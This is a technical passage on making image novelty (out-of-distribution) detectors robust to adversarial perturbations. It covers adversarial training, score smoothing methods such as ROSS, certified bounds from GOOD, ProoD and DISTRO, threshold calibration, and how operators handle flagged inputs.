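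By contrast, a HALO network trained on German traffic signs kept an AUROC of 0.943 when both the known and novel images were altered. The novel images were close-up textures, a rough stand-in for fog. An unfamiliar traffic sign would be much harder to tell apart from the known ones, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would flag one.

Training takes longer because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, one update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual, and adding a matching batch of outliers doubles that. Training HALO's ResNet-18 took an hour and a quarter on one H100 processor, and a longer run with extra data took 23 hours. AROS took 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet on a smaller processor.

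An operator who uses real outliers has to find and check them. If the outliers for a vehicle classifier include photographs of cars, training will penalise the network for recognising cars. The outliers should also resemble the novel inputs the system is likely to receive, which the operator may not know. AROS avoids this search by using artificial features, which can be quite crude. Replacing them with random noise in feature space lowered AUROC under attack only from 0.801 to 0.765 on CIFAR-100 images, and adding photographs of food raised it to 0.816.

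Finally, the operator gives up much of the convenience of a post-hoc detector. After changing the network, the operator has to recheck its accuracy, score and threshold, and the size of the perturbations used in training is a guess about future attackers. AROS offers a partial compromise because its final stage can be added to an ordinary classifier. The classifier would keep its accuracy, but the detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images to 0.567 under attack, which is only slightly better than chance.

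## Smoothing the score and certifying it

Adversarial training replaces the classifier. An operator who wants to keep the existing classifier can instead change how the detector scores an input, usually by scoring altered versions of that input. This can make attacks harder, but it doesn't show how much damage a better attack could do. A certificate sets a proven limit on that damage, but only for changes to the input of a stated kind and size.

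### Nudging the input before scoring it

ODIN, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced, divides the logits by a large temperature $T$ and nudges each image in the direction that raises its MSP:

$$x' = x + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)\big) .$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. For a large $T$, the highest softmax probability is approximately

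$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar f}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. ODIN therefore ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds that the temperature generally helps more than the nudge.

The nudge helps because it tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of novel ones, but its size needs tuning. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method tested 21 sizes on an equal mix of known and novel images, and repeated the search for each collection of novel images. An operator who doesn't know what novel inputs to expect can't tune the size this way.

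PRO, from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), instead changes each image in several small steps to lower its score. It relies on the observation that the scores of novel images fall more easily. Enevoldsen and colleagues found the opposite for the maximum logit, which their false-novelty attack lowered more for known images. The shape of softmax may explain part of the difference. Suppose there are only two classes, and the top logit exceeds the other by 7 for a known image and by 1 for a novel one. Reducing both gaps by 0.5 lowers the MSP by 0.0006 for the known image and by 0.109 for the novel one. The known image had the higher MSP before the change and still does, so a larger fall for novel images doesn't by itself improve detection.

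Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN and PRO each protect against only one direction of attack. If an attacker has already raised a novel image's score, ODIN's nudge probably can't raise it much further, but it still raises the scores of unaltered known images. PRO should help in the same way when the attacker has lowered the scores of known images.

The results for PRO mostly fit this argument. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, PRO improved the AUROC of GEN, a score based on a generalised entropy, from 0.260 to 0.560 when the attacker lowered the scores of known images. The AUROC rose only from 0.035 to 0.105 when the attacker raised the scores of novel images. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 4/255, PRO made fDBD slightly worse against attacks that raised the scores of novel images.

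The evidence for ODIN is mixed. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 4/255, ODIN did better than MSP when the scores of novel images were raised (0.314 against 0.218) and worse when the scores of known images were lowered (0.278 against 0.324). On CIFAR-10, with the same budget, ODIN was within two points of MSP in both cases.

### ROSS and the median of noisy copies

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues built, adds random noise instead of a nudge in a chosen direction. It works with any familiarity score and needs no retraining:

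1. Make 25 copies of the input, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel value, and score each copy.
2. Take the median of the 25 scores, $M$.
3. Measure how far each score lies from $M$ and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, $D$.
4. Compare $M$ with a gate $g$, the value that 95% of held-out known images exceed. If $M$ is above the gate, add a bonus that grows as $D$ shrinks.

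The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(g, M) + \max(0, M-g)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{D}\right),$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. The table works through three invented images with five noisy copies each and a gate of 5.

| Image | Scores of the copies | $M$ | $D$ | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (known) | 8.6, 8.8, 9.0, 9.1, 9.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Tractor (novel) | 6.0, 7.0, 9.0, 10.0, 12.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
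| Garden shed (novel) | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The car and the tractor have the same median, but the car's scores vary less, so it gets a larger bonus. The shed's scores are even more stable, but its median is below the gate, so it gets no bonus. The median also ignores outliers. If the car's highest score were 30 instead of 9.3, the mean would rise from about 9.0 to 13.1, but the median would stay at 9.0.

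The bonus never moves an image across the gate $g$, because images below the gate keep their median and images above it stay above. If the operator also uses $g$ as the detector's threshold, ROSS makes the same decisions as the plain median. In the example, a threshold of 5 accepts both the car and the tractor, and only a threshold between 9.1 and 10 separates them. Stoica and colleagues describe the gate as the standard 95% threshold, yet they report an FPR95 of 45.8% for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.8% for the median alone. The threshold in their test must therefore have differed from the gate. The bonus can affect decisions only if the gate is lower than the threshold.

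The bonus also depends on the scale of the base score. MSP is close to 1 for every copy of a confidently classified image, so $D$ might be 0.0001, which would multiply the excess over the gate by 501. If every copy's MSP rounds to exactly 1, $D$ is zero and the formula fails, so an implementation needs a minimum value for $D$. With MSP on CIFAR-10, ROSS and a ranking by stability alone both had an average FPR95 of 43.98%, which suggests the bonus dominated the score.

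Known images don't always have more stable scores than novel ones. Ranking images by stability alone, with GEN as the base score, gave an AUROC of 0.705 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet. Values below 0.5 mean that the scores of known images varied more than those of novel ones. On these two datasets, ROSS had almost the same AUROC as the median alone, so including stability made little difference.

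### How well ROSS resists attacks

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, averaged over six collections of novel images. The middle column is the FPR95 when the attacker raised the scores of novel images.

| Detector | AUROC, novel raised | Novel accepted, % | AUROC, known lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO with GEN | 0.105 | 99.8 | 0.560 |
| PRO with fDBD | 0.196 | 99.5 | 0.541 |
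| ROSS with MSP | 0.527 | 89.8 | 0.523 |
| ROSS with energy | 0.512 | 93.7 | 0.570 |
| ROSS with GEN | 0.543 | 88.1 | 0.569 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.588 | 82.0 | 0.591 |

Unlike PRO, ROSS is about equally robust in both directions. But all the ROSS results at this budget are near chance, which would be an AUROC of 0.5 with 95% of novel images accepted. ROSS prevents the attacker from reversing the ranking, but it doesn't leave a usable detector. At 2/255, ROSS with fDBD reaches an AUROC of 0.810 but still accepts 51% of the altered novel images.

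More noise gives more protection up to a point but worsens detection on unaltered images. These are the AUROCs for ROSS with GEN when the attacker raises the scores of novel images.

| Noise level | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

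At a noise level of 0.25, the attack barely changes the result, because the noise has already made detection almost impossible. An operator who expects only very small changes would do better with a noise level of 0.05 than with the 0.1 that Stoica and colleagues chose.

ROSS added little computing time on one consumer graphics card because the card processed the 25 copies in parallel. Scoring an image took 11.4 milliseconds with ROSS and 9.6 with MSP alone. The copies would add more time on a card that is already fully occupied.

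### What the adaptive test leaves open

Most of these attacks followed the gradient of the base score and ignored the noise that the detector adds. Stoica and colleagues argue that ROSS resists gradient attacks because it computes no gradients itself, but an attacker can still compute the gradient of each noisy copy's score.

They tried only one attack through the noise, mentioned in the section on testing. It used five copies and a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and did less damage than the attack on the base score. They attribute this to the noise making the gradients less precise, and cite earlier work in which averaging over the noise helped an attacker only at noise levels of 0.5 or more.

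That explanation is plausible, but the simpler attack may still not be the worst case. The attack through the noise could have used the same perturbations that the simpler attack found, so its weaker result shows that its search missed better perturbations within its budget. The median may be one reason. With five copies, its gradient comes only from the middle one, so each step may follow a single noisy sample.

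A stronger test would start from the perturbation that works best on the base score, then raise the average score over perhaps a hundred fresh noisy copies. It would also reduce the spread of those scores, since a novel image above the gate gets a bonus when its scores vary little. The published adaptive test doesn't cover the full 25 copies, the 8/255 budget or the larger datasets, so the figures for ROSS are an upper limit on its robustness to perturbations of each size.

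### What a certificate proves

A certificate for a novelty detector is a proven bound on the score of every input within the perturbation budget:

$$S(x') \leq u(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon .$$

If the upper bound $u(x)$ is below the threshold, no allowed change to the novel input $x$ can get it accepted. To protect a known input from being wrongly flagged as novel, the operator needs a lower bound instead.

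An attack shows only that the score can rise at least as far as that attack raised it. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives an example of how misleading an attack result can be. ATOM's developers had reported nearly perfect AUROCs under attack at a budget of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 network with several methods and starting points, and lowered its AUROC on house numbers to 0.086 at a budget of only 0.01, about a third as large. In the HALO experiments, ATOM still had an average AUROC of 0.646 at 8/255 when novel images were altered to raise their scores. That attack may have been too weak, although the test images differed.

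Researchers summarise certificates with a guaranteed AUROC. To compute it, they leave the known images unaltered and use the upper bound $u(x)$ as each novel image's score. The true worst-case AUROC for attacks on novel images lies between this value and the AUROC under the strongest attack found so far.

### Interval bound propagation in GOOD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtain their bounds by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ for each pixel value. To find the highest value a unit can reach, it combines positive weights with the top of each range and negative weights with the bottom:

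$$\overline{z}_l = \text{ReLU}\big(W_l^{+}\,\overline{z}_{l-1} + W_l^{-}\,\underline{z}_{l-1} + b_l\big) .$$

Here $W_l^{+}$ and $W_l^{-}$ hold the positive and negative weights of layer $l$. Swapping the two ends of the ranges gives the lowest value.

Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.3, the budget is 0.1, and a unit has weights of 2 and −3 and no bias. Before ReLU, the unit's lowest value is 2·0.4 − 3·0.4 = −0.4 and its highest is 2·0.6 − 3·0.2 = 0.6. After ReLU, its range is 0 to 0.6.

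These bounds are always valid but can be much too wide. If a second unit has the same weights, the difference between the two outputs is always zero. But the method treats their ranges as independent, so it bounds the difference between −0.6 and 0.6. In an ordinary deep network, errors like this grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

In the last layer, the method bounds the differences between logits, because these differences determine MSP. With three classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, MSP can't exceed $1/(1+2e^{-1})$, or 0.576. Bounding MLS is simpler, since the largest of the logits' upper bounds is also an upper bound on MLS.

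GOOD trains the network to keep these bounds low on a collection of outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the resulting CIFAR-10 network's MSP provably stays below 22.7% when each pixel value changes by up to 0.01. The lowest possible MSP with ten classes is 10%.

Applying the bound to every outlier made ordinary detection worse on CIFAR-10, probably because the outlier collection contained images of the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained a version with the bound applied only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds. On CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC without an attack rose from 0.700 to 0.856, but the guaranteed AUROC fell from 0.542 to 0.423.

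Certificates work much better when the known classes are easy to tell from everything else. For a network trained on house numbers, GOOD guaranteed AUROCs of at least 0.973 on three collections of ordinary photographs, even with a budget of 0.03. The network labelled 96.3% of the house numbers correctly.

### ProoD's certified discriminator

GOOD needs a shallow classifier, which limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid this by certifying a separate small network. Their method, ProoD, trains this discriminator to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that an image is known, and combines it with the class probabilities $c_k(x)$ of an ordinary classifier:

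$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K} .$$

When $q$ is near zero, every class gets nearly the same probability, whatever the classifier's output. Since $c_k$ can't exceed 1, an upper bound $\overline{q}$ on the discriminator also bounds MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x') \leq \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\overline{q}(x) .$$

With ten classes and a $\overline{q}$ of 0.2, MSP can't exceed 0.28, even if an attacker has complete control of the classifier's output.

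In the table, CIFAR-10 is the known data, house numbers are the novel data, and the budget is 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with the same outliers, applying its bound to 80% of them.

| Detector | Accuracy, % | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4 | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| Discriminator alone | – | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
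| ProoD | 95.0 | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD provides its certificate with almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary detection. The certificate is also tight. On every collection in the main comparison, the attacked AUROC is at most 1.4 points above the guaranteed minimum, so a better attack could lower the AUROC only slightly further.

But the guarantee is barely better than chance, and it is useless at a fixed threshold. When ProoD's threshold was set to accept 95% of known CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 100% of the attacked house-number images and 99.7% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including their own, can give useful guarantees on FPR95, the false-positive rate at this threshold.

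The formula shows why the guaranteed AUROC is low. An attacker can make the classifier fully confident, so only the discriminator limits the score of an attacked image. The discriminator also caps the scores of known images, and some fall below that cap because the classifier is unsure of their class. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC therefore can't exceed the discriminator's own, which is only 0.656 here. Meinke and colleagues tried ten discriminator designs and found no relationship between size and performance.

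ProoD also limits the score far from the training data, where Hein and colleagues had shown that ordinary networks become extremely confident. The discriminator's final weights are all negative, and they multiply ReLU outputs, which can't be negative. As an image moves outwards along a ray and those outputs grow, $q$ falls towards zero and MSP towards $1/K$. The proof requires at least one of the outputs to keep growing, which happened in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

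Training the CIFAR discriminator took about 16 hours on one graphics card, and training the classifier took four more. For high-resolution animal photographs, the discriminator took 44 hours and the classifier 15 hours on four larger cards. An operator can also add the discriminator to an existing classifier, as long as that classifier gives low confidence to unaltered outliers. Adding it leaves the predicted labels unchanged, and for CIFAR-100 images it lowered the guaranteed AUROC only from 0.461 to 0.447.

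### Certificates from random noise

Random noise can also support a certificate, without interval bounds or special training. Suppose a share $s$ of an image's noisy copies score above the threshold, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean distance $r$, that share can rise to at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s) + r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The median score stays below the threshold as long as this share is less than half. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $r = 0.1$, fewer than 15.9% of the copies may score above the threshold to begin with.

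This is median smoothing, the technique ROSS uses, but the certified distance is far too small to cover the attacks used to test ROSS. In an image with 3,072 values, a Euclidean distance of 0.1 allows every value to change by only 0.0018, less than half the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, more than 17 times the standard deviation of the noise. Stoica and colleagues therefore claim only that ROSS resisted attacks in tests, and do not claim a proof of robustness.

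Stronger noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to classify. Denoised smoothing deals with this by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise, removing it with a diffusion model, and giving the cleaned image to the existing classifier.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) applies denoised smoothing to novelty detection. Its detector, DISTRO, puts a one-step denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. At a noise level of 0.12, adding the denoiser to a classifier trained with outlier exposure raised the share of known CIFAR-10 images with a certified correct label from 31.5% to 82.3%.

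For novelty, Franco and colleagues average the class probabilities over many noisy copies and call the highest average $p$. If $p$ is above 0.5, they prove that no change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can raise it above

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.12$, this gives a bound of 0.80 for changes of length up to 0.03. Once $p$ exceeds about 0.66, the bound is above 1 and is uninformative, because probabilities never exceed 1.

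When $p$ is 0.5 or less, the DISTRO paper gives the image a score of 0. A novel image without a certificate therefore counts as safely detected, although an attacker might still be able to raise its score. The paper also uses upper bounds for the known images, which a worst-case measure should not do. DISTRO's "guaranteed" AUROC of 0.890 on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a lower limit on its performance under attack. The paper's proof would support a sounder measure, because it shows that a change of length $r$ to any image can raise the averaged probability by at most $0.80\,r/\sigma$, whatever the value of $p$.

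The certified distances are also short. Franco and colleagues count an image as certified at any distance above zero. They use 10,000 noisy copies per image and allow an error rate of 0.1%, so the certified distance is at most about 0.38, even if all the copies agree. ProoD's bound covers changes of up to 0.01 per value, which can add up to a distance of 0.55, so this procedure could never certify an image against all of them.

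DISTRO had an average AUROC of 0.832 on CIFAR-10 under actual attacks of up to 0.01 per value, compared with 0.642 for ProoD. When Franco and colleagues retrained both with the same architecture and outliers, the gap narrowed, with DISTRO at 0.717 and ProoD at 0.646. They note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks less effective, so some of DISTRO's advantage may come from weak attacks. Its guaranteed AUROC against attacks of the same size was no better than ProoD's, because both rely on the discriminator.

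### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate covers only changes of the stated kind and size. A limit of 0.01 per pixel value doesn't cover a sticker that greatly changes a few pixels, a rotation, or a change in lighting. The same network can have useful bounds at a larger limit, but the operator has to compute them. At 8/255, ProoD's guarantees remained good on CIFAR-10 but were quite weak on CIFAR-100.

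GOOD and ProoD also protect only against attacks that make novel images look familiar. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave known images unprotected, so an attacker can still make them look novel. An upper bound also does not show that an accepted input is genuine, because the input may have been altered before it arrived. To rule out an attack within the budget, the operator would need a lower bound showing that every image close enough to be the original would also have been accepted.

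The proof holds for any input, including kinds of novelty absent from training, but the bound may be too high to be useful. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC ranged from 0.822 on cropped photographs of scenes to 0.350 on uniform random noise. An operator can measure the guaranteed AUROC only for the kinds of novelty they have thought to collect.

Finally, a certificate can't correct mistakes the detector makes on unaltered images. The upper bound is never lower than the unaltered image's score, so if the detector already accepts a tractor as a car, the certificate can't show that it will flag the tractor. Even when a detector separates similar classes well, it may be impossible to guarantee that it will under attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a GOOD network on handwritten digits, and it told digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.990. With an attack budget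 of 0.3, which is large but common for such images, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.033.

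## Setting the threshold and handling flagged inputs in operation

Whichever score and training method an operator chooses, someone has to set the threshold and decide what happens to flagged inputs. Known data is enough to set the false-alarm rate, the share of known inputs that the detector flags as novel. But weighing false alarms against missed novel inputs also requires examples of novel inputs, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out.

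### Holding out known data

The threshold should be set on known inputs that were not used to build the detector. A network often gives its training images higher scores than new ones, so a threshold set on training images flags too many new ones. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of known inputs flagged 19.4% when set on training data and 10.0% when set on held-out data. One of Borji's detectors had a 77% false-alarm rate because its threshold was set on training data.

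*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how to divide the data. It used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images to train a classifier, 2,000 to pick the best saved version, 1,000 to compute feature averages, and 1,000 to fit combined scores and list candidate thresholds. It used another 1,000 only to choose among those thresholds, and 10,000 for the final test.

Held-out data still leaves sampling error. If an operator uses 1,000 images to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of known inputs, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%, provided that new inputs come from the same source. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a looser limit. With $m$ independent calibration inputs and a target rate $q$, the true false-alarm rate is at most

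$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a 5% target and 95% confidence, this gives 9.3% with 1,000 inputs and 6.4% with 10,000. As the paper notes, controlling false alarms doesn't limit the number of misses.

Testing more candidate thresholds requires more calibration data. Gogulapati bounded the share of accepted images from known classes that the network mislabeled, using a bound that held for 315 rules at once. Even for a rule that made no errors, it would take 171 accepted images to show an error rate below 5%, compared with 59 for a single rule fixed in advance. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold on the entropy of the softmax output met the 5% limit and accepted 84.8% of test images, 2.05% of which were mislabeled. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not meet the limit at any threshold. The experiment used one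 network and no novel images.

### What the error rates mean at a realistic base rate

Suppose a detector receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, and its FPR95 is 50%. An attacker then alters all the novel inputs, which raises the FPR95 to 99%.

| | Known flagged | Novel flagged | Novel accepted | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
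| No attack | 4,950 | 500 | 500 | 9.2% |
| Novel inputs altered | 4,950 | 10 | 990 | 0.2% |

Even without an attack, staff check about eleven flags for each novel input they find. The attack nearly eliminates the real finds, but the number of flags falls only from 5,450 to 4,960, so someone who watches only that number could easily miss the attack. Counting confirmed novel inputs would reveal this attack, but not a smaller one. If an attacker adds 100 altered inputs to ordinary traffic, about 99 get through and the count rises by one.

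Moving the threshold reduces either missed novel inputs or false alarms and increases the other. Suppose that accepting only 90% of known inputs would catch 650 novel inputs instead of 500. Catching the extra 150 would add 4,950 false alarms, or 33 for each extra catch, compared with about ten for each of the first 500. The operator should decide whether avoiding one more miss is worth 33 false alarms, rather than use the average across all 650 catches.

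An FPR95 of 50% may be optimistic. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, cite values from 60% to 96% on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. An operator's own estimate can also be too low if it relies on novel classes that were used as outliers in training. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, found that most methods did well on new images of such classes but tended to do poorly on classes they had never seen.

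Staff can estimate how many novel inputs the detector misses by labelling a random sample of the inputs it accepts. In the example without an attack, 500 of the 94,550 accepted inputs are novel, so a daily sample of 1,000 would contain about five. Under the attack it would contain about ten. Daily counts vary too much to distinguish the two cases, but weekly totals of about 37 and 73 would be hard to confuse. This advice is based on arithmetic rather than a field trial.

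### Why one threshold treats classes unequally

Typical logits differ from class to class. If known cars usually have a top logit near 9 and known lorries near 6, a threshold of 5 will flag many more lorries than cars. Guarrera and colleagues measured this effect by grouping known images by predicted class. They set one MLS threshold to accept 95% of all known images, then set a separate threshold for each group to accept 95% of its images. The table shows percentages.

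| Known data | Accepted in each class, one threshold | Novel accepted, one threshold | Novel accepted, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2 to 97.5 | 39 | 42 |
| German traffic signs | 75.9 to 100 | 33 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.8 to 100 | 73 | 71 |
| ImageNet | 72.9 to 100 | 57 | 65 |

With one threshold for all classes, the detector flagged about 24% of known images in the worst traffic-sign class. The overall false-alarm rate therefore depends on how common each class is in the incoming images. An attacker can raise it by submitting many unaltered images from the worst class.

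Setting a separate threshold for each class reduces the differences in acceptance rate between classes, but probably by less than the published figures suggest. Guarrera and colleagues report that this brought the acceptance rate for every CIFAR-10 class to between 94.9% and 95.0%. With about 1,000 images per class, sampling error alone should produce differences of around 0.7 percentage points, so they probably set the thresholds using the same images they tested on. With class thresholds, the detector also misses slightly more novel images on CIFAR-10 and eight percentage points more on ImageNet.

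They also warn that rare classes may have too few images for a meaningful threshold. If the threshold is the lowest score among 20 images, the actual false-alarm rate for that class could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. An operator could use the shared threshold for such classes until they have more images. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) simplifies tuning by applying one quantile to each class's scores.

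### Normalising the score with GHOST

In *GHOST* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues keep one threshold and change the score instead. For each class $k$, they compute the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of every feature $d$ over the correctly classified training images. They then divide a new input's top logit by its total deviation from the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{GHOST}} = \frac{f_k}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_{d} \frac{|z_d - \mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}} .$$

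In the earlier example with two features, cars have means of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The garden shed, with features (5, 5), has a logit of 5, while a known car with features (3, 1.5) has a logit of 3, so MLS ranks the shed as more familiar. GHOST divides each logit by the input's deviation, which is 6 for the shed and 2 for the car. The scores are then 0.83 and 1.5, which correctly rank the car as more familiar. An implementation should check for negative top logits, because dividing them by a large deviation raises the score.

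The table gives results for a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and lower values are better in every column. Class variation is the standard deviation of the classes' correct-recognition rates divided by their mean, measured at a threshold that accepts 10% of novel images.

| Novel images | FPR95, %: MSP | MLS | GHOST | Class variation: MSP | MLS | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
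| ImageNet-21K, easy | 65 | 63 | 58 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet-21K, hard | 75 | 74 | 62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| NINCO | 65 | 62 | 47 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| OpenImage-O | 52 | 49 | 26 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

GHOST reduces misses and the inequality between classes without retraining, and it stores only two numbers for each feature in each class. It still accepts 62% of the hard ImageNet-21K images. These experiments include no attack, and an attacker with access to gradients could raise the logit, reduce the deviation, or both.

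### Ranking decisions by their risk

Operators who can't change the model or its acceptance rule can still choose which decisions to check. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) presents MPRisk, a method that estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong. It works with systems that compare an input's features to a stored prototype of each known class.

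A Bayesian model gives each input a probability $P_k$ for every known class and a single probability $P_0$ for all unknown classes together. The prior is "mixed" because it represents known classes as separate points and unknown ones as a continuum. If the system accepts an input as class $c$, the risk of false familiarity is $P_0$, and the risk of a wrong label is the sum of $P_j$ over the other known classes. If it rejects the input, the risk of false novelty is $1-P_0$.

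A fourth term in MPRisk accounts for poor image quality. A badly blurred car may lie far from every prototype, so rejecting it would seem certain to be correct. The term therefore assigns a higher risk to rejection when the features are too imprecise to point to any particular unknown class.

The final score is a weighted sum of the four terms. Suppose the system accepts two inputs as cars. The first has probabilities of 0.6 for car, 0.35 for bus and 0.05 for unknown, and the second has 0.6 for car and 0.4 for unknown. Both decisions have a 40% chance of being wrong. If treating an unknown input as familiar counts ten times as much as a wrong label, the weighted risks are 0.85 and 4, so staff should check the second input first.

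Erlygin and colleagues tested the ranking on nine collections of faces, whales, voices and text. They removed the decisions ranked riskiest first and measured how quickly the remaining ones improved, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. They set each system's threshold by its false positive identification rate, which in face-recognition evaluations is the rate at which a system matches unenrolled people to enrolled ones (*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, 2026).

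With that rate at 20% on the face collection IJB-C, MPRisk scored 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the earlier Bayesian method HolUE and 0.70 for MSP. MPRisk was clearly better than HolUE on five of the nine collections and clearly worse on one, which consists of questions from Yahoo Answers.

The gains depend on tuning the weights with labelled errors. With equal weights and a rate of 10%, MPRisk scored 0.44 on IJB-C, compared with 0.75 for MSP. On Yahoo Answers, where most errors were false novelties, tuning made MPRisk worse than chance at finding false familiarities, with an AUROC of 0.20. An operator who mainly wants to avoid missing novel inputs should choose weights that reflect that priority. Erlygin and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

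For such an operator, the main benefit is a way to find suspicious inputs among those the detector accepted, which flags alone would miss. The operator still needs a random sample to estimate how many there are. MPRisk also needs prototypes and an estimate of feature quality, so logits alone are not enough. It has not been tested against an attack, and moving a novel input's features onto a known prototype would probably lower the input's estimated risk too.

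### What a flag should trigger

Gogulapati lists the usual options for a flagged image: abstain, or pass it to a person or a slower model. A system that must act immediately needs a safe default. The comparison below is based on reasoning, since none of these experiments tested the responses in operation.

If a toll camera charges cars, buses and lorries different rates but charges nothing when it abstains, the operator loses revenue on every false alarm, and lorry drivers gain by making their lorries look novel. Having a person check each flagged photograph avoids this, but at 30 seconds each, the 5,450 daily flags in the example would take about 45 hours. Charging the lowest rate and allowing a later correction costs little when a flag is false, as 91% of them are.

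Safe defaults need more care when they carry their own risks. If a self-driving car checks ten video frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. These often come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike. Braking hard at each one would be dangerous, but slowing gradually after several flags in a row might not be.

An attacker can also use false novelties to overload reviewers. Suppose staff can check 6,000 inputs a day, and an attacker adds 5,000 altered known inputs that the detector flags. The queue grows to 10,450, and if staff pick from it at random, they reach only about 287 of the 500 novel inputs. Accepting more inputs to shorten the queue would let even more novel inputs through. Guarrera and colleagues warn that many false alarms can make a detection system less sensitive in this way.

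A quota for each sender would stop one source from filling the queue, though an attacker with many accounts could get around it. Inputs that nobody has time to check should stay on the safe default instead of being accepted automatically.

Hiding the scores blocks query attacks that rely on them, like Zaro's, but it doesn't stop corrupted copies or perturbations made on another model. It also prevents users from judging how far to trust an accepted label.

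Limiting queries helps more against repeated attempts, but not if the detector is weak. At an FPR95 of 50%, an attacker who can try different unaltered novel images needs about two attempts on average to get one past the detector. Both measures take little effort and are worth considering, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the detector is robust.

### Watching for drift and recalibrating

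Known inputs change over time as cameras age, seasons pass and new car models appear. Operators can tell from the number of flags that something has changed, but not what. If the example's daily flags rise from 5,450 to 9,000, the false-alarm rate may have risen from 5% to 8.6%, or the number of novel inputs may have risen from 1,000 to about 8,900. Labelling 200 of the flagged inputs would usually show which had happened, since about 11 would be novel in the first case and 99 in the second.

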